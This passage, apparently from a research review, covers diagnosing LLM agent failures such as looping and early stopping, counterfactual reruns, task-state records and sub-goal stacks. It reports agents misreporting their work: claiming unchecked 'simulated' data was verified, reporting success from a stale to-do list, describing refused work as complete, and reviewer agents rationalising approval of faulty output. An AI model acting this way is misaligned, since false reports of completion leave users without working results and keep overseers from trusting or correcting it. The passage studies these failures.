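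The tasks in a benchmark also affect how often a label appears. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks in one collection of agent runs came through responses from online services. But 84.6 per cent of the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, a high count of loops may only mean that a benchmark has many tasks that make loops likely.

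### Where the failure began

A label like "step repetition" describes behaviour seen late in a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced failures to their origin by having Claude read 95 failed runs, nearly all from multi-agent systems, and record the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the larger of their two collections, this fault typically appeared 18 per cent of the way through the run.

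The same symptom had different causes. Of the 33 runs with repeated steps, 17 began with a bad decision, 7 with an invented fact or result, and 6 with a misread or ignored observation. The 22 runs that ended too early had equally varied causes. In one example from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent falsely believed that Alex had received the question, and more willingness to give up would not have corrected that belief, even though a reader might label the run a failure to stop.

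In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88 per cent), no agent acted on it. The breakdown of these 60 runs is the study's most useful result for distinguishing failures of commitment from limits of capability. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, so the agents may have overlooked it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. These 19 are better candidates for commitment failure, because the agent had stated the problem.

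Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically an agent made a new plan that kept the false belief behind the old one, and the loop returned in another form. An agent can thrash this way even if it keeps its goal and is willing to change its methods.

These records have weaknesses. The annotator knew that each run had failed, which makes contrary evidence easier to spot, and no human checked a sample. Independently of the annotator, a text search of the larger collection showed that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the run. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the people who labeled the collection blamed an agent other than the one that crashed.

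### Automatic checks for stopping and looping

Some researchers turn labels into rules that a program can apply. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, wrote one for each of ten failure modes in their tool AgentScope. Three of them concern stopping and looping:

$$\text{stopped too early: } \neg\,\mathrm{goalMet}(\text{last output},\ \text{end requirements})$$

$$\text{failed to stop: } |N_{\text{post}}| > 0 \ \wedge\ \mathrm{continued}(n_f, N_{\text{post}})$$

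$$\text{looped: } \exists t:\ \mathrm{loopRepeat}\big((n_{t-k},\dots,n_{t-1}),\ (n_t,\dots,n_{t+k-1})\big)$$

Here $n_f$ is the step with the agent's final answer, $N_{\text{post}}$ is the set of steps after it, and $k$ is the length of the repeated segment. A language model answers the yes-or-no questions goalMet, continued and loopRepeat. The loop rule therefore compares two neighbouring stretches of a run by meaning and can catch a reworded repeat that an exact comparison would miss.

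The rule for stopping too early flags the checkout agent, because the agent's instructions required forty passing tests. But it would also flag an agent that honestly reported a locked folder, since that agent's output doesn't meet the requirements either, and the rule doesn't take into account whether the work could still be done. The rule for failing to stop applies only after a final answer, so it would miss an agent that keeps trying to edit the locked folder and never gives one.

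*iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, uses simpler rules based on step count and score. A failed run that ended before the 50-step limit is a "premature stop" if it scored at least 0.67, and otherwise the agent "gave up". In one premature stop, GPT-5.4 found the right taxi fare but stopped without pressing the button to request the ride. These rules are easy to reproduce, but an agent that wrongly believed it had finished also counts as giving up. To detect loops, the researchers tried flagging three nearly identical actions in a row, but this caught harmless scrolling. They relied on it only for a Qwen model, whose loops were so extreme that half of its failures in one setting triggered the rule.

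Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope, which splits the diagnosis into narrow questions, on 303 runs in which they had planted a failure. With GPT-5.1 answering the questions without access to the correct solution, AgentScope included the right type of failure among its guesses in 45.9 per cent of runs and identified the exact step in 31.4 per cent. When GPT-5.1 read the whole run at once instead, the figures were 18.2 and 3.6 per cent. Splitting the diagnosis clearly helped, but AgentScope still missed the right type in more than half of the runs.

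### Finding the first mistake

An agent's first mistake may leave no visible trace, so other tools look for it directly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. They asked six frontier models to find the first mistake, and the best result was 26.8 per cent on programming runs and 32.3 per cent on computer-use runs. They also trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on the human labels, and it did better than all six.

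Their data support treating loops as symptoms. Only 35 per cent of faulty actions, which include repeated and invalid commands, were new errors, and the rest followed from earlier ones. Among reasoning errors, 69 per cent were new. In programming runs, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. This resembles the self-conditioning that planted errors produced in controlled experiments, but mistakes would also cluster in a hard stretch of a task.

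About 43 per cent of failed runs had no single turning point. In the others, the turning point depends on how it is defined. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault, and in 37 of 88 runs they placed it before the step that human labellers had called decisive. AgentScope instead picks the error that best explains the bad outcome, which may come near the end. An agent that misreads a file at step 2 and quits at step 11 fails twice. It might not have needed to quit if the misreading had been corrected, but not letting it quit might also have given it time to correct the misreading itself.

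### Rerunning from the point of failure

A rerun can test such a claim. The investigator restores the files and the agent's history as they were at a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the same agent continue. The table lists six such reruns for an agent that quit, with the result to expect from each if a single explanation is true.

| Test | Commitment failure | Capability failure | Harness fault |
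|---|---|---|---|
| Give the unfinished step to a fresh agent | Succeeds | Fails, unless the long history was the problem | Fails if the fresh agent uses the same faulty tool |
| Restore a missing record | No change | Little change if the model cannot use the record | Improves if the harness had removed it |
| Replace an error-filled history with a clean one | Little change | Improves if the errors were disrupting the model | No change |
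| Refuse the stop | Continues and succeeds | Continues without progress, or stops again | Continues and meets the same fault |
| Resample from the same point | Sometimes continues, and then succeeds | Fails nearly every time | Fails nearly every time, in a similar way |
| Repair the tool message | No change | No change if the message was already clear enough | Improves |

A single rerun proves little, because an agent's choices are partly random. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. But if an agent would succeed in 10 per cent of reruns by chance, five attempts will include at least one success 41 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples a step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes.

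Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a placebo. They restore the run, replace one action and let the agent continue $k$ times, then do the same with the agent's original action:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{original}}}{k}$$

$S_{\text{new}}$ is the number of continuations that succeed after the replacement, and $S_{\text{original}}$ is the number that succeed after the original action. Subtracting $S_{\text{original}}$ from $S_{\text{new}}$ removes successes that came merely from having another try. The paper uses five continuations per action on 62 runs in which small models had failed at office work for an online shop.

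Grok 4.7, the best of 13 diagnosing models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points by replacing one action per run. These agents could therefore often finish the job after a single correction, although that correction may have supplied the step they could not find. When a strong diagnosing model could change only the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so some of these failures were impossible, or at least harder, to fix at the end of the run.

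Restoring a run exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed program in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, and restoring that position removed every difference. An investigator who compares restored copies only with each other would miss this kind of error. The error may not always matter, since the final outcomes were the same in every case.

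### The checkout run, rerun

Suppose the shop owner hires an investigator to rerun the checkout agent from just after step 10, when two of the forty tests are failing. The test tool reports only how many tests fail, and the harness has replaced the text of checkout.py with a line giving its length. The investigator continues each version 20 times and counts the runs in which all forty tests pass.

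| Version | Bug fixed (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Resampled with nothing changed | 2 |
| Fresh agent, same tools | 13 |
| Text of checkout.py restored | 4 |
| Clean history | 9 |
| Stop refused | 5 |
| Test tool shows which tests fail and why | 11 |
| Repaired test tool and stop refused | 18 |

In 16 of the 20 runs with nothing changed, the agent stopped while tests were failing, so quitting at step 11 was not a fluke. But a stable habit and a missing ability would both produce repeated failures, so this count alone doesn't show which is the cause. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of personal assistants, 64.8 per cent of failures came from goals that the same system missed in all three attempts, and those counts don't show the cause either. The two successes are more informative. The agent had its original history and tools, so it could sometimes do the whole repair under the conditions of the run,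 unless it succeeded by a lucky guess.

The unchanged version is also the baseline for the others. People usually investigate runs that failed, and some of those failed by bad luck, so a rerun tends to look better whatever the investigator changes. Repairing the test tool led to 9 more successes than the baseline, a gain of 45 percentage points. If the repair had no effect, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons. Refusing the stop led to only 3 more successes, and a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in ten.

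### What a fresh agent can and cannot prove

The fresh agent fixed the bug in 13 runs, so the model can trace the shipping fee from one file into another. This doesn't show that the original agent could do so at step 11, because the fresh agent had a short context with no failed searches or abandoned changes in it. A model can lose accuracy late in a run, as the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues showed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, concludes that doing well on separate sub-tasks does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. The goal-directedness measure has the same problem.

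The investigator's instructions can help the fresh agent as well. "Find out where the shipping fee comes from" gives it the right question, which the original agent had to find for itself. A fairer test uses the owner's original request and pads the context with unrelated text to the length of the original history. If the fresh agent still fixes the bug in 12 or 13 runs, length is not the obstacle. If it succeeds in only 3, the original agent probably lacked the capability to fix the bug under the conditions of its run.

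### Changing the history

Replacing steps 3 to 10 with a clean account raised successes from 2 to 9, which suggests that the failed attempts were hindering the agent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies the same problem in small models, which may repeat a call that has just failed. But whoever writes the clean account knows what went wrong and may leave a clue in it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing it with an equally long history that contains nothing useful.

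The files must also match the new history, because deleting a mistake from the history does not undo it in the files. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each bug, and 36.5 per cent when the agents had to build on their own earlier work.

An investigator can also keep the text the same and change only who appears to have written it. In one experiment, models corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory instead of the model's own reasoning. If the checkout agent recovered once its failed changes were presented as a colleague's work, neither the length nor the content of the history could explain its earlier failure. The model would be able to spot the problem but fail to do so in its own work. It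 is hard to say whether this is a lack of capability or of commitment, because the model may have no control over how it treats its own text.

Restoring the text of checkout.py made little difference here, with 4 successes against 2. If it had helped, the investigator would still need to rule out the possibility that any added text prompts the agent to look again. Serval controlled for this in the ledger experiment, where an exact statement of the current count worked better than neutral text of the same length. The wording also matters, since in the record-removal test by Chen and colleagues, the model still repeated a call 29.0 per cent of the time when a note stated what it would return, well above the rate with the full record.

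A record can also be in the context but unusable. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) distinguishes information that is missing from the context, degraded, buried among other text, or polluted by errors. To find out which applies, its method edits the context at one decision and compares the model's next choice with and without the edit. This takes less computation than rerunning the whole task and avoids the differences that build up later in a run, but a better next step does not guarantee that the agent will finish the task.

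### Refusing the stop and repairing the tool

This run is a mixed case because the harness didn't show the agent which tests failed or why, and the agent also quit too soon. With the broken test tool, when the investigator refused the stop, the agent usually went back to rewriting checkout.py without making progress, which on its own would suggest a capability failure. With the tool repaired, refusing the stop raised the number of successes from 11 to 18, which shows that the agent could finish most of the time but often stopped before it had.

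Even this result doesn't establish a commitment failure, because the refusal may have corrected a false belief. If the investigator wrote "two tests still fail, keep working", an agent that had taken the failures for an old, unrelated problem would learn that they mattered. The investigator can test for this by sending only "please continue", which gives the instruction without the fact. If that works equally well, the agent didn't need new information to continue. The investigator should also try the same refusal on a task that really is blocked, to check that it doesn't cause over-persistence.

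Success after repairing a tool's message could mean that the old message was faulty or that the model was weak, since a new message that names the failing tests and prints their errors may spare the agent some of the reasoning. Running a stronger model with the old message helps to distinguish the two. If the stronger model also fails, the old message probably left out something essential. If it requests the details and succeeds, the first model could have done the same, provided that it had enough information to request them.

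Blame is hard to divide in a mixed case because the effects of the changes can interact. Repairing the tool alone gained 9 runs and refusing the stop alone gained 3, but both together gained 16. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such interactions between steps with Shapley values, which average the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could be made. The repair gains 9 if it comes first and 13 if it comes second (16 − 3), for an average of 11. The refusal gains 3 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second (16 − 9), for an average of 5. These averages add up to 16, but they don't show that refusing the stop achieved little without the repair.

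## Trials of written task state

An agent may loop or quit because it has lost track of its task. Engineers try to prevent this with written task state, which is a record, kept outside the model's running text, of the goal, the finished work and the remaining work. Comparing an agent with and without the record can also help explain a failure, because the record should help most if the agent had forgotten something.

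### What the record contains

Suppose the checkout agent had kept a record and, after reading checkout.py, had opened pricing.py, removed a second shipping charge it found there, and run the tests.

| Field | Before | After three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Charge for shipping once when a customer uses a discount code | Unchanged |
| Requirements | Orders without a code must cost the same as before | Unchanged |
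| Done | Read checkout.py, which loads pricing.py | Also read pricing.py and removed a second charge there |
| Remaining | Read pricing.py, fix the bug, run the tests | Fix the last failing test |
| Failed attempts | Searching for "shipping_fee" finds nothing | Unchanged |
| Completion test | All 40 tests pass (last result: 38) | All 40 tests pass (last result: 39) |

An agent that has lost its earlier context can still tell from the last row that the job is unfinished. The list of failed attempts is meant to prevent loops, but ledgers of past actions did not reduce looping in *DeLoop*.

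The model can write the record through a tool, or the harness can fill it in. A model can record anything it has identified, but it can also record its own mistakes as facts. A harness can reliably record only what a program can check, such as a test result. Some harnesses add the record to every message, some repeat it every few turns, and others leave it in a file. The record survives context compression because the harness stores it separately and puts it back after summarising or clearing the history. If the record is only a file, however, the model needs some indication that the file exists and has to open it again.

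### To-do lists and progress files

Claude Code launched with a to-do list that the model wrote at the start and ticked off as it worked. According to Anthropic, the model still often forgot what it had to do, so engineers added a reminder every five turns. Later models treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list, even after realising that they needed to change course, and Anthropic replaced the list with a more flexible tool. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the reminders had committed these models too strongly to their means.

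Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a written record for projects that span many sessions, each starting with an empty context. When engineers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website, it tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context partway through. In the next session, the model had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that much of the work existed, and declare the job done.

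To prevent this, the engineers had the first session list more than 200 features the website needed, all marked as failing and each with steps for checking it. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), based on a talk by Anthropic staff, describes the routine for later sessions. The agent reads a progress file, checks that the application still runs, picks one failing feature, builds it and tries it in a browser. It marks the feature as passing only if the check succeeds.

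The agent probably claimed to be finished too early because it mistakenly believed the website was complete. A new session started with a short request and a partly built website, which gave little indication of how much was missing. The feature list supplied that information.

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* reports that some models stop early because they hurry to finish as they approach what they believe is their context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this even when the harness compressed its history, so the engineers cleared the context and gave a fresh agent a written handover. Opus 4.5 mostly did not have the problem, and the engineers dropped the resets. A model that hurries still has its goal but may misjudge how much context is left. Anthropic's guidance for Claude 4 models suggests telling the model that the harness will compress its context and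 that it should not stop early to save tokens.

The engineers also tried removing parts of the harness. Opus 4.6 no longer needed its work divided into short stages. But without a separate planner to write a specification, the agent started building at once and produced an application with fewer features. These are the engineers' judgements of particular builds, which are weaker evidence than trials with many runs and fixed scoring.

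*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) tested a computer-use agent with and without state and context management on 93 tasks involving several applications. The full agent scored 83.19 points. Without this management, it scored 78.08 when it kept every screenshot and 77.08 when it kept only the latest, so a complete visual history did not make up for the loss. But each version ran only once, and the change affected more than the written plan, so the plan's contribution is unknown.

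### Memory that the agent manages

CORAL, the system in *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent decide what to record and when to clear its context. It gives the agent two extra tools. One updates a memory of the plan, its finished and pending steps, and the facts the agent has verified. The other deletes the conversation and restarts the agent with its instructions, the question and the memory.

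The table shows accuracy on two sets of research questions, GAIA and the harder BrowseComp, for models with no training in using the tools.

| Model | Questions | Without memory tools (%) | With memory tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GAIA | 17.5 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | GAIA | 19.4 | 20.4 |
| QwQ-32B | GAIA | 26.2 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | GAIA | 34.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GAIA | 60.2 | 65.0 |
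| Claude Sonnet 4 | BrowseComp | 22.7 | 30.7 |

The smallest model did worse because it could not reliably write tool calls when it had four tools instead of two. Claude Sonnet 4 answered five more questions correctly out of 103 on GAIA and twelve more out of 150 on BrowseComp, so chance may account for part of its gains.

With CORAL's tools, Qwen3-8B made 21.8 model calls per question instead of 45.3, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point. *DeLoop* also cut the same model's steps sharply while barely raising its success rate. Training then raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy with CORAL to 42.8 per cent. The training examples, produced by Claude Sonnet 4, also demonstrated how to search and reason, so this gain cannot be attributed to better memory alone.

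After training, the agent cleared its context only 0.21 times per question. It did so about twice as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the agent clears its context more when a run is difficult, rather than because clearing it causes failures.

A single success is hard to credit to the memory tools, as one BrowseComp question shows. Without the tools, the agent wrongly identified a company as Coca-Cola on its fifth turn, spent more than thirty turns searching for a song that did not exist, and gave up. With them, it recorded the right company, Bumble Bee Seafoods, and eventually found the answer. The tools helped the agent keep track of a long chain of facts, but the agent may simply have guessed better at the start.

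### When the user changes the task

A record of requirements has to change with them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, represent what the user currently wants as a set of goals $G_t$, which can change in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Add}(g):\quad & G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \{g\} \\
\mathrm{Delete}(g):\quad & G_{t+1} = G_t \setminus \{g\} \\
\mathrm{Replace}(g,g'):\quad & G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}
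\end{aligned}$$

The researchers turned 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries, into conversations where the user replaces an earlier goal, such as by asking for a program in Python and later wanting it in JavaScript instead. They scored the agent's answer against the final requirements.

The system, STATEFORGE, has a model update the set after every message. It also removes conclusions that depended on a withdrawn goal, then places the current requirements just before the user's latest message. The table shows mean scores out of 1 for Qwen3.5-122B.

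| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation with another form of compression | 0.392 |
| The conversation and STATEFORGE's record | 0.467 |
| The conversation and an exact list of final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final requirements in one message, with no earlier conversation | 0.778 |

Summaries barely helped, perhaps because a summary can preserve both the old requirement and the new one. STATEFORGE recovered about a quarter of the 0.411 points lost in conversation, and the exact list recovered 44 per cent. The rest of the loss probably occurred because the outdated requirements, or earlier work based on them, continued to influence the answer. Forgetting the requirements does not explain it, because the model had an exact list of them. The length of the conversation also explains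 little of it, because the model scored 0.734 over the same number of turns when the user stated the final requirements at the start and never changed them.

It is also unclear how much STATEFORGE's careful bookkeeping matters. In a second run, STATEFORGE scored 0.428 and a neutral recap matched for model calls and tokens scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restating the task just before the answer.

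### How strongly should the record bind?

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared showing an agent its state, telling it what the state implies, and enforcing it. They represent a project as

$$G = (V, E, \sigma, \alpha)$$

where $V$ is the set of steps and $E$ specifies which steps must come before others. The function $\sigma$ gives each step's status, which can be to do, blocked, done or cancelled, and $\alpha$ contains finished steps that the user has asked the agent to repeat. A step counts as done only when a receipt proves that the agent carried it out.

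In each run, a simulated user gave the agent a project plan, with steps such as choosing a supplier and placing an order, then asked for steps out of sequence over 44 turns. Partway through, the user cancelled a step. Some messages were traps, such as one that mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every requested step that was ready, did so only once except for the step it was asked to repeat, and did nothing it should not have done.

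The table shows the percentage of the 128 runs in each setting that succeeded with ten-step plans. "Thinking" means the model reasoned before each reply.

| How the state reached the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through the conversation | 38 | 80 | 25 |
| As an accurate checklist with every message | 55 | 80 | 32 |
| As an instruction, such as that the step is already done | 84 | 88 | 68 |
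| As an instruction, with software refusing forbidden steps | 98 | 95 | 98 |

When the models ran without thinking, many failures remained even with an accurate checklist. In one run, the larger model noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then booked it again. The model had not forgotten the status, but this was not necessarily a commitment failure either, because it may have read the user's new message as a new order. A direct instruction helped much more than the checklist, perhaps because the model no longer had to work out what the status meant for the current request.

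The checklist helped the thinking model more on harder plans, which had 15 steps and more dependencies. It raised success on these plans from 63 to 88 per cent. Keeping track of the state was probably a large part of their difficulty.

Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70 per cent of runs with a ledger that it wrote itself and nobody checked, compared with 55 per cent with the accurate checklist. Zhang, Kweon and Han suggest that writing the state influences behaviour more strongly than reading it. Having to update the ledger may also have made the model consider each step's status before acting, much as thinking does.

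We can learn little about an agent from high success with enforcement. A simple program that has no memory and books every step the user mentions scores 100 per cent when the software has the exact plan and blocks every forbidden step. Enforcement also can't make an agent carry out a step it has neglected.

The benefit of enforcement depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. In a test of airline customer service, enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39 to 54 per cent but did not improve that of Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely broke the enforced rules. In the project test, success with enforcement fell from 100 to 78 per cent when another model reworded the users' requests, because the software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step. Success with the checklist hardly changed.

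### Remembering to act later

An agent can remember an intention when someone asks about it and still fail to act at the right moment. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for the ability to act later without being asked. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it by having models continue an activity through a simulated week while deciding whether any postponed task was due. The test is 80 decisions long (*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, 2026).

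Liu and Gabriel compared eight models in eight set-ups. A GPT-5.4 agent did best, with an F1 score of 65.1 per cent. F1 scores fall when an agent misses tasks or takes unnecessary actions. No strategy for improving memory worked best for every model.

*TriggerBench* (2026) compared how well models act on information unprompted with how well they answer direct questions about the same kind of information. With 100,000 tokens of context, models still answered almost perfectly, so the information was available to them, but their ability to act on it unprompted declined sharply. An agent that can state its goal when asked may therefore fail to use it when deciding whether to stop, so asking is a poor test of whether the goal was guiding the run.

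More forceful reminders do not always help. When Zhang, Kweon and Han tested their methods on one week of PM-Bench, Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 when shown the record and 0.70 to 0.72 with the instruction and enforcement methods. For Qwen3.6-35B, enforcing the software's judgement of what was due lowered the score to 0.55, from 0.63 with the conversation alone. The software refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct.

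### How records go wrong

An entry can become false a few steps after the agent writes it. If the checkout agent records that only checkout.py uses a certain function, a later edit to another file may make that untrue, and the entry's wording won't show it. *StateTape* (2026) addresses this by linking entries to the code they describe and tracking the agent's edits. In a test with Claude Sonnet 5, replacing this tracking with a model's judgement of the text lowered the score by 3.1 points.

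A to-do list can also show work as done after that work has been lost. The software blog pushtoprod describes an agent that resumed a task from a partly completed list, although the code branch was empty because the earlier work had not been saved. The agent relied on the list and reported success. The developer then made the harness save work after a failure and told the agent to compare the list with the code before continuing.

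Agents sometimes mark unfinished work as done because they judge it poorly. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own work, and even a separate reviewing agent sometimes identified a real fault and then rationalised approving the work. In one test, an agent built a game-making program whose characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, so a completion test that checked only for their appearance would have passed. Anthropic's engineers had to revise the reviewer's instructions several times before they found its judgements reasonable.

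The harness can cause false reports too. In the project experiment, Qwen3.6-35B described the work as complete in 70 of 86 cases where the software had refused to book it, because the agent did not learn of the refusal until the next turn. Telling the agent in the same turn eliminated these false reports.

How much harm a wrong entry does depends partly on whether the agent can check it. Zhu and colleagues altered CORAL's memory during runs that had otherwise succeeded. When they changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the wrong plan. When they changed a fact, the agent often noticed if the original search results were still in its context, but it never recovered if a reset had deleted them. Zhu and colleagues did not report how often each outcome occurred, but the comparison supports storing a link to the evidence beside each fact so the agent can check it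 again.

Errors in a written record can be especially harmful when software strictly enforces it. When Zhang, Kweon and Han introduced errors into the state their enforcement software relied on, the success rate fell from 98 to 72 per cent with an average of 0.8 errors per run, and to 6 per cent with 6.5. Marking a single unfinished step as done was enough to make a run fail.

Unticked tasks show how much work was left, but not that the agent chose to quit. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examined nine pieces of real work, some of them parts of the same project. Their files listed 581 tasks, and agents had marked 288 of them as done. Some of the work had been interrupted, including a book revision with 42 of its 152 tasks complete.

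### Was memory the limit?

If an agent fails without a written record but succeeds when an accurate one restores information it had lost, memory was probably the limit. As with other changes to the history, the investigator has to check that a recap of the same length without that information does not work equally well.

If the agent stops despite a correct record, forgetting alone does not explain why. The agent may have overlooked the record, failed to work out the next step, or chosen to stop with work unfinished. Giving it the next step as a direct instruction helps to separate these possibilities. If it then finishes the task, it could carry out the step but had not worked it out from the record, whereas if it tries and fails, it probably lacks the skill.

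More written information will not give an agent that skill. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested files of background information about software projects in 288 runs on 17 tasks, with two coding agents. The files did not measurably change how often the agents produced correct code. The agents struggled mostly with writing the code, not with missing knowledge about the project. The files did not track the agents' progress, so the result does not rule out a benefit from task state. But a record of the remaining work would not have taught the agents how to do it.

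## Trials of sub-goal stacks

A sub-goal stack shows an agent what remains, as a to-do list does, but also why it is doing its current step, because each entry serves the goal beneath it. The agent works only on the top entry. When that entry succeeds or fails, the agent removes it and returns to the goal beneath.

### How a stack works

The agent, or software that watches it, repeats five steps:

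1. Push: when a smaller problem blocks the current goal, add it to the top of the stack as a sub-goal, with its reason, a success condition and a failure condition.
2. Act only on the top sub-goal.
3. Pop: remove that sub-goal when either condition holds.
4. Replace the record of the finished work with a summary of the result.
5. Resume the goal beneath, with the summary in view.

The two ways out match Cohen and Levesque's grounds for dropping a goal.

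Suppose the checkout agent has found the second shipping charge but can't test the fix because a package called moneyfmt is missing.

| What happened | Stack afterwards, with the current goal last |
|---|---|
| The owner asked for the repair | Fix the double charge |
| The agent removed the second charge, but the tests would not start without moneyfmt | Fix the double charge → Get the tests running |
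| Installing moneyfmt failed because the computer had no compiler | Fix the double charge → Get the tests running → Install a compiler |
| The compiler installed | Fix the double charge → Get the tests running |
| The package installed and the tests ran, with 39 of 40 passing | Fix the double charge |
| The agent corrected the last fault and all 40 passed | Empty |

The sub-goal "Get the tests running" exists because the agent cannot check its repair without the tests. It succeeds when all forty tests run, whether or not they pass, and fails when the agent has no permitted way left to install the package.

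By the fifth row, the history of an agent without a stack ends in many lines about compilers and packages. The agent was last trying to get the tests to run, and now they do, so it may report success while one test still fails. It could also lose the original goal earlier, if the harness compressed the history during the installation and the summary described the whole task as installing moneyfmt. With a stack, the agent still has the original goal after the installation, along with a success condition that hasn't been met.

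Suppose the agent is not allowed to install a compiler. That sub-goal fails, so the agent returns to the sub-goal of getting the tests running and might look for a ready-made copy of the package. If it finds none, that sub-goal fails too, and the agent can tell the owner that it has changed the code but could not test it.

### Goal stacks before language models

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which researchers at SRI International built in the 1980s, already used nested goals. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes how it could control a robot on a space station. The robot is fetching a wrench for an astronaut when it notices a warning light for a faulty jet. It deals with the fault, then goes back to fetching the wrench.

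PRS has a library of procedures whose steps are sub-goals, and pursuing a sub-goal can start another procedure. *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* (Georgeff and Ingrand) describes an intention as a procedure and all the sub-procedures in use to carry it out. PRS can hold several intentions at once and suspend some of them, so it has something like several stacks. *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) explains that, by default, PRS does not reconsider a method that has not failed, even if a better one appears.

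Computer models of human thinking used similar structures. Soar creates a sub-goal when it cannot decide what to do next, and removes the sub-goal once it can decide. Early versions of ACT-R also had a goal stack, but later versions dropped it.

PRS tests its conditions against a database of facts written in logic. An LLM agent usually has to judge from text whether a sub-goal is finished, which makes popping much less reliable.

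### Who opens and closes the sub-goals

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes JANUS, part of a memory system called Hippocam, which manages the stack from outside the working agent. JANUS is a second language model that reads the conversation before each of the agent's turns, opens or closes entries, and adds a note about what to pursue next. Each entry states a purpose rather than an action. For example, "Find out where the shipping fee comes from" stays open while the agent reads one file after another. JANUS can close an entry only on the basis of something the agent has concluded, because tool output that the agent has not interpreted does not count as evidence.

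In *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the agent manages its own stack. It has one tool for adding a sub-goal and another for concluding one, and the stack can be at most three levels deep. The agent sees its work on the current sub-goal (the "live frame") in full, while its model compresses the rest into summaries. AdMem also has a long-term memory. The agent states what it expects before each action, and a second model compares this with the result and stores a lesson for later tasks.

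ReAcTree, by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), gives each sub-goal to a separate agent with its own context. An agent whose sub-goal is too complex can divide it among new agents, and the path from the first agent to the one currently working serves as the stack. In one test, the task was to put a cooked slice of potato in the fridge. An ordinary agent sliced the potato but didn't cook it, while ReAcTree made cooking one of its four sub-goals and completed it.

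*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets one agent inside Codex handle nested sub-goals itself, to avoid having to instruct separate agents and collect their results. When the agent finishes a sub-goal, such as checking that some code compiles, the harness replaces the details of that work with the result but keeps the full record of the unfinished work around it.

ProLoop, a system for household robots by Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), does not nest its sub-goals. A language model sets one at a time, so ProLoop is mainly a test of deciding when a sub-goal is finished. Another model turns the sub-goal into a list of conditions, such as "the mug is hot". After each action, a small trained classifier labels each condition as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and a fixed rule combines the labels:

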